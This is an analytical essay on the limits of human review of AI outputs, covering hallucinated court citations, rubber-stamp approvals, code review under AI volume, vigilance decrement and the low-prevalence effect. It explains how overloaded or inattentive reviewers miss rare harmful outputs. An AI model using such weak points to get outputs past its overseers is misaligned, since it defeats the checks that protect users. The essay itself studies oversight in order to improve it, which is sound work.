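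Shaw and Nave tested the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Outside a laboratory, people seldom learn within seconds that an answer was wrong. The experiments also differ from ordinary use because the puzzles were designed to mislead, little was at stake, and no one would keep using an assistant that gets half of its answers wrong. If an assistant is nearly always right, following it without checking may be sensible, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge.

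### When does a check pay?

Suppose a shop owner often asks a model whether she can deduct an expense from her taxes. One answer in 50 is wrong, and acting on a wrong answer costs her $200. Five minutes on the tax authority's website would reveal an error 70 percent of the time. She values her time at $30 an hour, so each check costs her $2.50. Checking pays if:

error rate × loss × chance that the check finds the error > cost of the check

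The left side is 0.02 × $200 × 0.7, or $2.80, so she gains 30 cents on average by checking. If a new version of the model makes half as many errors, the left side falls to $1.40 and checking costs more than it saves, although one answer in a hundred is still wrong. With these numbers, she should stop checking once the error rate drops below about 1.8 percent.

Over 1,000 such answers, the results are:

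| Error rate | Does she check? | Wrong answers | Errors she catches | Errors she acts on | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | yes | 20 | 14 | 6 | $3,700 |
| 1 percent | no | 10 | 0 | 10 | $2,000 |

The better model saves her $1,700, so she is right to stop checking. But she now acts on ten wrong answers instead of six. Improving a model can therefore increase the number of errors its users act on.

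People could do better by checking only the doubtful answers, if they can tell which ones those are. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident on average when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. They were more often correct on the puzzles where they felt surer, but their confidence was not a reliable guide to when the chatbot was wrong.

Hardly anybody does this calculation, and the shop owner doesn't know the model's error rate. But people do respond to how much time and effort checking takes. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) describes research in which people accepted less certainty about their answers to reasoning problems when the problems took longer to solve. If the same applies to judging AI outputs, people will check each page of a twenty-page report less thoroughly than they check a two-line reply.

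Checking is worth less to the person asking when someone else bears the loss. Suppose a tax adviser asks, and her client pays the $200 if the answer is wrong. She expects each mistake to cost her $20 in lost business. At an error rate of 2 percent, the check is worth only 28 cents to her, and it won't cover its cost to her until almost 18 percent of the answers are wrong. But it is worth $2.80 to her and the client together, which is more than it costs. The client might gladly pay her to check, but he can't easily see whether she has.

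### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers are in a similar position to the tax adviser, but they have a professional duty to check what they file, and courts can punish them if they don't. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recounts how a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 over a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. That case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became the best-known example. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a more recent one, in which a California lawyer relied on fictitious or inaccurate citations in three separate filings. The judge barred the lawyer from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs.

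Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain AI hallucinations. According to the software vendor Vaquill, the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025.

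Many of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Legal Reader cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which 60 percent of the American cases involved people representing themselves. If that share holds for the October total, about 600 American cases remain, and most of those presumably involve a lawyer.

LawDistrict also classified 3,609 errors in these cases. In 53 percent of the errors, the cited case didn't exist. A lawyer can usually discover this by searching a legal database, which takes a minute or two. Another 26 percent misrepresented a real case, which a lawyer would have to read the judgment to catch. Rereading the brief is not enough to catch either kind of error, because an invented citation looks like a real one.

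Lawyers have reason to check AI answers, since even research tools built for them hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 percent, according to a 2025 article that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites. But the fines for such errors are small on average. LawDistrict counted a little over $1.15 million in monetary sanctions, or roughly $1,000 for each American case since the start of 2025.

Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so a five-minute check costs $25. Suppose also that 17 percent of a tool's answers contain an error, courts notice one error in ten, and the fine is $1,000. A check that finds 70 percent of errors would then save her $11.90 in fines on average. With a fine of $10,000, it would save $119. The one in ten is a guess, and the calculation leaves out suspension, embarrassment and the risk of losing the case, which may matter more to her than the fine. But it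 suggests that current fines may be too low to make checking worthwhile. Much of the work falls to judges, clerks and opposing lawyers, who have to look up the citations that she didn't.

Some courts have made the duty to check citations more explicit. UNC Law Library mentions a new rule in one American state that requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The rule may make bad citations harder to excuse, but a lawyer can sign such a statement without looking up the citations.

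The number of cases in the database doesn't measure how often people skip the check. With some exceptions, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that no court mentioned in a decision. The faster growth in 2026 could be because more people are filing unchecked work, more people are using AI, or judges have become better at spotting invented material.

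Calculating a rate would also require the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody knows. The 2,184 cases would be about 0.2 percent of one million such filings, or 0.01 percent of twenty million. A lawyer who looked up every citation and deleted the invented ones before filing would not appear in the database.

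## What happens when people must approve more than they can read?

Staff who approve an AI system's outputs for an employer usually can't choose how many they have to check, and the outputs may arrive faster than anyone can read them. A lawyer, by contrast, controls how many citations she has to look up because she decides how many to put in her brief.

Suppose a company employs twenty reviewers who each read for six hours a day. Together they have 432,000 seconds of reading time a day. The table shows how long they can spend on each item, and how much text a reviewer can read in that time at 240 words a minute.

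| Items to approve each day | Seconds per item | Words a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 43 | 173 |
| 50,000 | 8.6 | 35 |
| 300,000 | 1.4 | 6 |

With 300,000 items, the team could keep spending 43 seconds on each item and read 10,000, leaving 290,000 unapproved. Its review coverage would be 3.3 percent. It could instead approve everything at 1.4 seconds an item, and the log would then list 300,000 approvals, each with a reviewer's name. An auditor who only counted approvals would think the team more diligent in the second case.

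### Automation bias and complacency

Reviewers who do have 43 seconds may not use them, partly because of automation bias, which leads to two kinds of mistake. A claims officer may pay a bill because the software recommends it, even though the file shows that the patient never had the treatment. Or he may miss a duplicate bill because the software gave no warning. A related problem is complacency, when a person checks too rarely on a machine that usually works.

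In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and bias and concluded that attention is central to both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

Parasuraman ran one of the best-known of these experiments with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. Participants whose system stayed equally reliable throughout caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught about four fifths. When people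 had only the gauges to watch, they caught most failures under either condition.

### Is it the volume, the workload or the machine's record?

The flight simulation points to competing tasks and a steady record as causes. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tested the effect of AI quality by having 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs each, with recommendations from a better or worse AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each CV, followed its recommendations more readily, and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. Everyone had the same number of CVs, so volume can't explain the difference.

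Lack of time can weaken human review even when no AI is involved. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on review capacity, cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Doctors' responses to computer warnings are harder to interpret. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn her about an allergy or a dangerous combination, and she can override the warning. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so a high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians dismiss them without reading. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied alerts for outpatients, where clinicians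 overrode a little over half, and judged 53 percent of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The other 47 percent are more worrying, but finding that figure required reviewing individual overrides.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit, and repeated reminders also lowered acceptance. But the researchers found no effect of overall workload. This seems to contradict the flight simulation, but Ancker's team measured how much work clinicians had in total, whereas the simulation gave people several things to do at once.

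Some inattention is also reasonable. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers can't call someone complacent for missing a failure without first working out how often a sensible person would have looked. Someone with three other dials to watch should look less often at the one that is nearly always right, and so will occasionally miss a fault. A reviewer whose AI system has been right 5,000 times in a row is in much the same position.

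All three causes therefore have some support, and their relative importance probably depends on the job. When a reviewer has 43 seconds per item, the machine's record and her other duties may determine whether she reads it properly, but with 1.4 seconds she can't read it however careful she is.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the American news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the health insurer Cigna turned down claims through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's illness. If the combination isn't on Cigna's list of accepted pairs, a company doctor signs the denial. Internal documents indicated that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000. A former Cigna doctor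 said that doctors could deny fifty claims at once in ten seconds.

At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One person working six hours a day could finish them in 17 days, so the doctors had enough time for the job as Cigna had designed it. According to former employees, that job didn't include opening the patient's file. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or about two months of work for 100 doctors.

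Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna had found that paying cheap claims cost less than reviewing them. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, denying the nerve tests could save money only if nobody examined the claims properly.

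Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer rebuttal, Cigna wrote that the process covers about 50 tests and procedures, that the software automatically approves 94 percent of the claims it checks, and that it uses no AI. Cigna said the check happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and a doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected code. It also maintains that its medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. In court, Cigna quoted Muney's description of the process as a cheap way to identify claims that it "had a right to deny", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

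The 94 percent and the 300,000 can both be right. If they cover the same period, the software checked about five million claims in two months and passed about 4.7 million. Those approvals don't show that anyone read the other 300,000. The rebuttal is stronger on the harm, since most of these bills were small and many patients never had to pay them. But many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and a doctor can't read a file in 1.2 seconds.

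Appeals could have corrected mistakes, but Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal, or 15,000 of the 300,000. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that showed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. One case doesn't show how often the software was wrong, and people who appeal are probably not typical of everyone who was refused.

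### Signing foreclosures without reading them

After the American housing crash, mortgage companies had to process far more foreclosures, in which a lender takes the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. Many foreclosures required a company employee to sign an affidavit, a sworn statement to the court about the debt. In 2010 several of these employees testified that they hadn't checked what they were swearing to. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems* describes the practice, which became known as robo-signing, as having a few people sign a large number of such documents.

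An employee of the lender GMAC signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and possibly as many as 10,000, according to testimony collected by ProPublica. If he worked six hours a day for twenty days a month, he had 432,000 seconds, the same as the twenty reviewers have in a day. That left 43 to 72 seconds per document, enough to read a short affidavit but not to compare it with the loan records. Neither he nor his team verified the information in the documents.

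A signer at OneWest Bank spent no more than 30 seconds on each document and trusted that an outside contractor had checked it. At Chase, an employee testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Both assumed that someone earlier in the process had read the records, which they could not confirm from the affidavit.

The lenders answered that the affidavits were true anyway. GMAC called the problem a "procedural error" and reported no evidence of factual misstatements, according to National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*. Jamie Dimon, head of JPMorgan Chase, denied that his bank was evicting people who deserved to keep their homes.

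Federal regulators then inspected 14 mortgage companies, which handled more than two-thirds of American mortgages. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) supports part of the lenders' defence, since the borrowers in about 2,800 files were seriously behind on their payments and the right company had brought the case. But signers often hadn't checked the documents or known enough to swear to them, and the companies hadn't hired enough staff to handle the increased volume. A limited number of foreclosures shouldn't have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy, was keeping up with a trial repayment plan, or had legal protection as a member of the armed forces.

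The regulators couldn't estimate how many such cases existed. They had read few files compared with the 2.4 million mortgages in foreclosure at the end of 2010, and they had chosen some of them because of complaints. Reading the affidavits would not necessarily have caught these cases either. An affidavit with the correct balance can look sound even if the borrower went bankrupt last week, and a reader would have to check the rest of the file or ask someone to find out.

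The false signatures did harm even where the balances were right, because they misled the courts about how much anyone had checked. A judge who knew that nobody had compared the affidavit with the records could have asked to see the records.

### Doubling the code

Software companies now face the same problem with AI-written code. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

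The company reached the goal after ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 percent of them had the company's label for AI-written code. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

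Over the study, the share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while AI tools came to review 84 percent. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the numbers:

| What people did | Out of 100 pull requests before | Out of the 310 that took their place |
|---|---|---|
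| reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| did not review it | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more code than before, but nine times as many changes were merged or dropped without any human review. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. But the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled, as one would expect if they had run out of time to examine the changes.

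Despite this, the share of pull requests that developers merged barely changed, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Much of the human review may have been unnecessary. Automatic review may have caught the serious errors, and reviewers may have spent their limited time on the changes that needed it. Consistent with this, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

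On the other reading, these measures can't detect the loss. Lenient reviewers merge bad code as readily as good code, so a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality. A developer undoes a change only after somebody notices the problem, and some faults stay hidden for years or make the code harder to modify without causing a failure. The company may also have used its AI label more often for safer changes. He and colleagues accept that the data rule out only a sudden drop in quality. I see no way to choose between the readings without checking a sample of the unreviewed changes for faults, which the study didn't do.

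Evidence from other projects is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. The review rate fell below 30 percent among what the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many coding agents at once.

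*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that people merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but that pull requests from four of five agents attracted more comments. A fast merge alone is therefore weak evidence that nobody reviewed the pull request.

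Users also usually say yes when a coding agent asks them for permission. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of its permission prompts.

### Limiting what enters review

If reviewers have too much to read, an obvious remedy is to hire more of them. Naito argues that this only delays the problem when the work keeps growing. He writes the condition for proper review as:

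number of items × reviewer time needed for each ≤ reviewer time available

Suppose the twenty reviewers are just keeping up with 10,000 items a day, and the number of items grows by 30 percent a year. Doubling the team to forty would give them only 2.6 years before they fell behind, because 1.3 to the power of 2.6 is about 2. A tool that permanently removed 95 percent of the work would give the original twenty 11.4 years. Slowing the growth can help more. If a fixed team still has some spare time, halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time until the work exceeds the team's capacity, and stopping the growth keeps the work within it.

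Naito therefore proposes limiting how much enters review. His main examples are patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit and AI makes submitting easier. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press connected the surge with AI drafting. Under his scheme, the office would estimate the work in each application from things a computer can count, such as claims, pages and references. It would admit applications up to a fixed total, and the rest would wait. The office would not need to judge an application's content before admitting it, because doing so would take reviewers' time or depend on an AI system that can be wrong.

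Naito acknowledges that the scheme has drawbacks. Someone with a good invention and a complicated application may have to wait because other people submitted worthless ones, and a wealthy applicant can wait more easily. His formula and his estimates of reviewers' workload are untested. In his simulation, which uses assumed growth rates, the limit delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving review alone. Most of that benefit disappeared if applicants learned to get round the limit within about six years.

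He also limits the argument to places where outsiders control the volume. A hospital that uses AI to help its own doctors with diagnosis can match the number of cases to its staff. The software company had similar control, since it set the target that doubled its reviewers' work and could have set another for how much of the code people had to read.

The volume is harder to control when AI agents send work to one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a possible failure. Suppose each of ten agents sends every other agent one message an hour, and a person must approve each message. That makes 90 approvals an hour, slightly more than one reviewer can do at 43 seconds each. Twenty agents would need 380, enough work for four or five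 reviewers. Real agents seldom all message each other, but the example shows that doubling the number of agents can more than quadruple the approvals.

### Would an approval step have helped the parcel company?

The doctors, signers and programmers in these cases were all there to approve something. At the parcel company, nobody reads the replies before they go out. Studies of rubber-stamping can help predict what would happen if the company added an approval step, but they don't describe what happens on nights without one.

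If the company gave its 200,000 daily replies to twenty reviewers, each reviewer would have about two seconds per reply. The customer waiting for insulin would probably still receive her tracking link, because the model had rated its own reply 5 out of 5 and the reviewer would have no time to question that score.

Even poor review might catch a few of the 20 urgent messages a day before the replies go out, whereas with no reader the company would catch none. In the flight simulation, the worst group still noticed a third of the failures, although they had far longer than two seconds and far fewer things to check. But the company would have to pay twenty salaries to catch those few messages, and its managers might relax because a person had approved every reply. Ben Green warned about this false sense of security in government.

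The company would do better to hold back for review only the messages that mention medicines or look different from the ones the engineer tested. If there were 2,000 of these a day, four reviewers could spend 43 seconds on each. They would have time to read the message about the insulin, if the filter had flagged it.

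## Would an attentive reviewer catch a rare harmful output?

The four reviewers who check the parcel company's held-back messages would have 43 seconds for each one. Even if they were conscientious and saw no AI score that might sway them, they could read the message about the insulin and let the tracking link go out.

Psychologists have found two separate reasons why careful people miss rare things. People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they monitor for them, which is called the vigilance decrement. They also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. This second effect can make a reviewer miss a harmful output even in the first message she reads in the morning, before her vigilance has had time to fall.

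### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by radar. They were well trained and had every reason to look carefully, but they missed more of the signals the longer they watched. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem for the Royal Air Force.

His volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white face, one step each second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in twenty minutes, about 1 percent of its movements, and the volunteers had to report each skip. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on monitoring by military crews, reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments by other researchers, detection usually stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes,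 and at least half of the drop came in the first 15.

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes how Mackworth also varied the conditions. Volunteers who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour of watching recovered completely. Others, who watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call, did worse overall but improved sharply once the caller urged them to try harder. Warning people to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display was in a "danger zone" made no difference.

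Psychologists still disagree about why people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch for them. One theory is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. In support of this theory, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that performance falls more steeply on harder tasks and that lack of sleep makes the fall worse. The rival theory is that the work is dull, so people start thinking about something else. In its favour, people report more stray thoughts as a session goes on, and they do better when the task is more varied or engaging.

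The telephone call seems to favour the wandering-attention theory, since encouragement can't replace attention that is used up. But a tired person can also make a short extra effort, and rewards have improved performance only briefly. A compromise theory holds that the supply of attention stays the same while people gradually lose control over where it goes. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested this theory and found that detection and control declined together, although Hemmerich and colleagues call the correlation relatively small.

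The cause matters to an employer because easier work should help if reviewers run out of attention, but could make matters worse if their minds wander. One experiment found no decline at an intermediate level of difficulty, but other researchers haven't always been able to repeat the result.

Some researchers doubt that the decline matters much outside the laboratory. Hancock argues that experimenters produce it by making people do monitoring they would never choose to do. In a study of mammogram reading, where a miss can be fatal, sensitivity did not fall over time. But drivers of automated cars do become worse at noticing critical events, and similar declines occur in surveillance and military monitoring. An employee told to approve customer replies all day is also doing monitoring that someone else imposed.

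According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect fewer signals when items arrive faster, even if the chance that any one item is a signal stays the same. Their performance also usually falls more steeply over time. Giving reviewers more items an hour could therefore make them less attentive as well as more hurried.

### Tools, suitcases and mammograms

A skip of Mackworth's pointer was over in a second, so anyone who looked away missed it. An AI output stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that mammograms also stay in view, so the finding that people miss brief, rare signals might not apply to reading them.

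*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that rarity causes misses even when people can look for as long as they like. Volunteers searched pictures of overlapping objects for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, they also decided much faster that a picture contained none.

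AI companies may be looking for harmful outputs much rarer than one in a hundred. Few laboratories can study such rates, because a volunteer would have to examine thousands of pictures to see a handful of targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) instead used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for forbidden items. The data covered about 200 million trials, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

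The detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, falling by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. But the players were searching for 78 kinds of item for fun. They also had less practice at recognising the rare ones, which could explain some of the misses.

In one study, practiced radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Even with these cases, only about 1 percent of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Fourteen radiologists read the added cases without noticing anything unusual, and missed 30 percent of the cancers in them. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists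 read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours. With cancer in half of the cases they were reading, they missed 12 percent of the cancers.

Radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting. But radiologists would presumably take more care with real patients, so motivation probably doesn't explain why they did worse in the clinic.

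### The mathematics of a missed message

Signal detection theory explains how a capable reviewer can miss so much without being careless. It assumes that each output gives her an impression of how harmful it is, which can be written as a number. These impressions average 0 for harmless outputs and a higher number, called d′ ("d prime"), for harmful ones. Both kinds vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some harmless outputs look worse than they are and some harmful ones look innocent. The larger d′ is, the better she can tell the two kinds apart, so d′ measures her sensitivity.

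She also needs a criterion, a number above which she rejects an output. With a lower criterion, she catches more harmful outputs but also rejects more harmless ones. The best criterion depends on p, the share of outputs that are harmful.

Suppose that letting a harmful output through is exactly as bad as rejecting a harmless one. She should then reject an output if it is more likely to be harmful than harmless. The best criterion is the impression x at which the two are equally likely:

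p × (height of the harmful curve at x) = (1 − p) × (height of the harmless curve at x)

For these two bell curves, the harmful curve's height divided by the harmless curve's height is e to the power of (d′x − d′²/2). Taking logarithms gives:

d′x − d′²/2 = ln((1 − p)/p)

Solving for x gives the best criterion:

x = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

When half of the outputs are harmful, the logarithm is zero and the criterion lies midway between the two averages. As harmful outputs become rarer, the criterion moves up and a larger share of them falls below it. The table shows the results for a good reviewer, with a d′ of 3, who would judge 93 percent of outputs correctly if half were harmful. The last column shows what she should catch if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

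| Share of outputs that are harmful | Best criterion, equal costs | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs rejected | Harmful outputs caught if a miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.03 | 49% | 0.12% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 3.80 | 21% | 0.007% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 4.57 | 6% | 0.0002% | 49% |

At the parcel company, 20 of the 200,000 daily messages, or 0.01 percent, are about urgently needed medicine. A reviewer with unlimited time and equal costs would catch about one of the 20. If the company's filter put all 20 into the queue of 2,000 held-back messages, they would make up 1 percent of it and she would catch about ten. (A later section covers what such filters can and can't do.)

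The reviewer makes as few mistakes as possible in both cases. She lets urgent messages through because she knows a message that looks slightly urgent is usually about an ordinary late parcel.

A missed insulin delivery is much worse than an unnecessary call to a customer, so the two errors should not be weighted equally. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the reviewer should subtract ln(100)/d′, or about 1.5, from her criterion. In the held-back queue, she would then catch about 19 of the 20 urgent messages and pass about 130 ordinary ones to staff unnecessarily. Her manager has to accept those 130, because complaining about them amounts to telling her to raise her criterion again, which will make her miss more urgent messages.

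People don't follow the formula exactly. On a rough calculation from Evans and colleagues' percentages, the radiologists' criterion was about 0.6 in the laboratory and 0.8 in the clinic. If a missed cancer and a false alarm were equally bad, the formula would have put the clinic criterion at about 4, and the radiologists would have found fewer than one cancer in a hundred there. Their actual criterion in the clinic would be best for somebody who thought a miss about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. Their d′ also seems to have been lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8, but with only 50 cancers that difference could be chance.

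*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see whether people's sensitivity or their criterion changes when targets are rare. Their criterion was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not change consistently. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because the smallest studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues also couldn't get the data they needed for more than half of the qualifying comparisons.

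More recently, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed missed rare targets mainly to wandering attention. In their experiment, reported in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. If wandering attention is the main cause, a searcher can miss a rare target because she has stopped looking properly, whatever her criterion is. The two explanations can both be true, and more interesting work might then reduce the low-prevalence effect as well as the vigilance decrement.

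### Does this apply to text?

The experiments on rare targets described above all used pictures, and reading is a different task. Anyone who looks at the right part of an X-ray can see a knife, but a polite reply with a tracking link looks fine unless the reviewer realises that insulin can't wait. She may also need to read a whole page to find one dangerous sentence, whereas an experienced searcher takes in much of a picture at a glance.

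There are still good reasons to expect rarity to affect readers. The formula concerns what people expect, and readers have expectations too. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, or between medical images and most other kinds of picture. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) also found that trained screeners miss rare targets.

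But rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items one at a time into categories without a sharp boundary. When one category became rare and participants got no feedback on their answers, they began to include more items in it. A reviewer judging whether messages are insulting may similarly become stricter as real insults become rarer, catching more borderline cases but also rejecting more harmless messages.

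The difference seems to depend partly on feedback. In the picture searches that Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion shifted more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of the time, they learned that they were right to find nothing, which reminded them how rare targets were. In two of the newer experiments that Caruso's team describes, on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, rarity raised the criterion only when people got feedback. Reviewers of AI outputs seldom find out what they missed, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. But radiologists don't get immediate feedback on each case either, and they missed far more cancers in the clinic.

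*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes a task closer to AI review. In its workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 written answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops recorded how people approached the task but not how many wrong marks they missed.

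There is therefore little direct evidence about people who review AI text. The experiments with pictures suggest that an attentive reviewer will miss a larger share of harmful outputs when they are rare, but they don't show how large that share will be. They also provide little evidence about the rates that matter most to AI companies. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used a prevalence of 2 to 5 percent, and few went below 1 percent, whereas one in a million of the invented provider's outputs is seriously harmful.

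### What helps reviewers

Breaks are the simplest remedy for falling vigilance. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely, but a company that copied it after every half-hour of work would need twice as many reviewers. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rest at least partly restores vigilance, and that people also do better when they control the pace. A manager could therefore have each new message appear only when the reviewer asks for it. But a rested reviewer still expects nearly every message to be harmless, so breaks don't remove the low-prevalence effect.

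Making people look longer also doesn't reliably remove the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods that failed. Searchers still missed rare targets disproportionately when they had to wait before answering, when they saw half of each display at a time, and when an eye tracker showed them where they hadn't looked. Recording them on video improved detection in general, but the gap between rare and common targets remained.

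Retraining with frequent targets has worked better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried in an earlier study. Only one increased detection. It interrupted the search with short blocks in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. They then returned to rare targets without feedback. False alarms also increased, as expected if people had become more willing to report a target.

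Feedback helps in these blocks because it shows people that targets are common. If a company gave its reviewers feedback on every ordinary message, they would mostly learn that there was nothing to find.

A company can also mix test items into the ordinary work. Many countries require airports to do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds an image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and then shows the screener whether she found it. The system also measures how often each screener misses one, and those who fall below a standard have to retrain. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could insert test mammograms in the same way to check screening quality.

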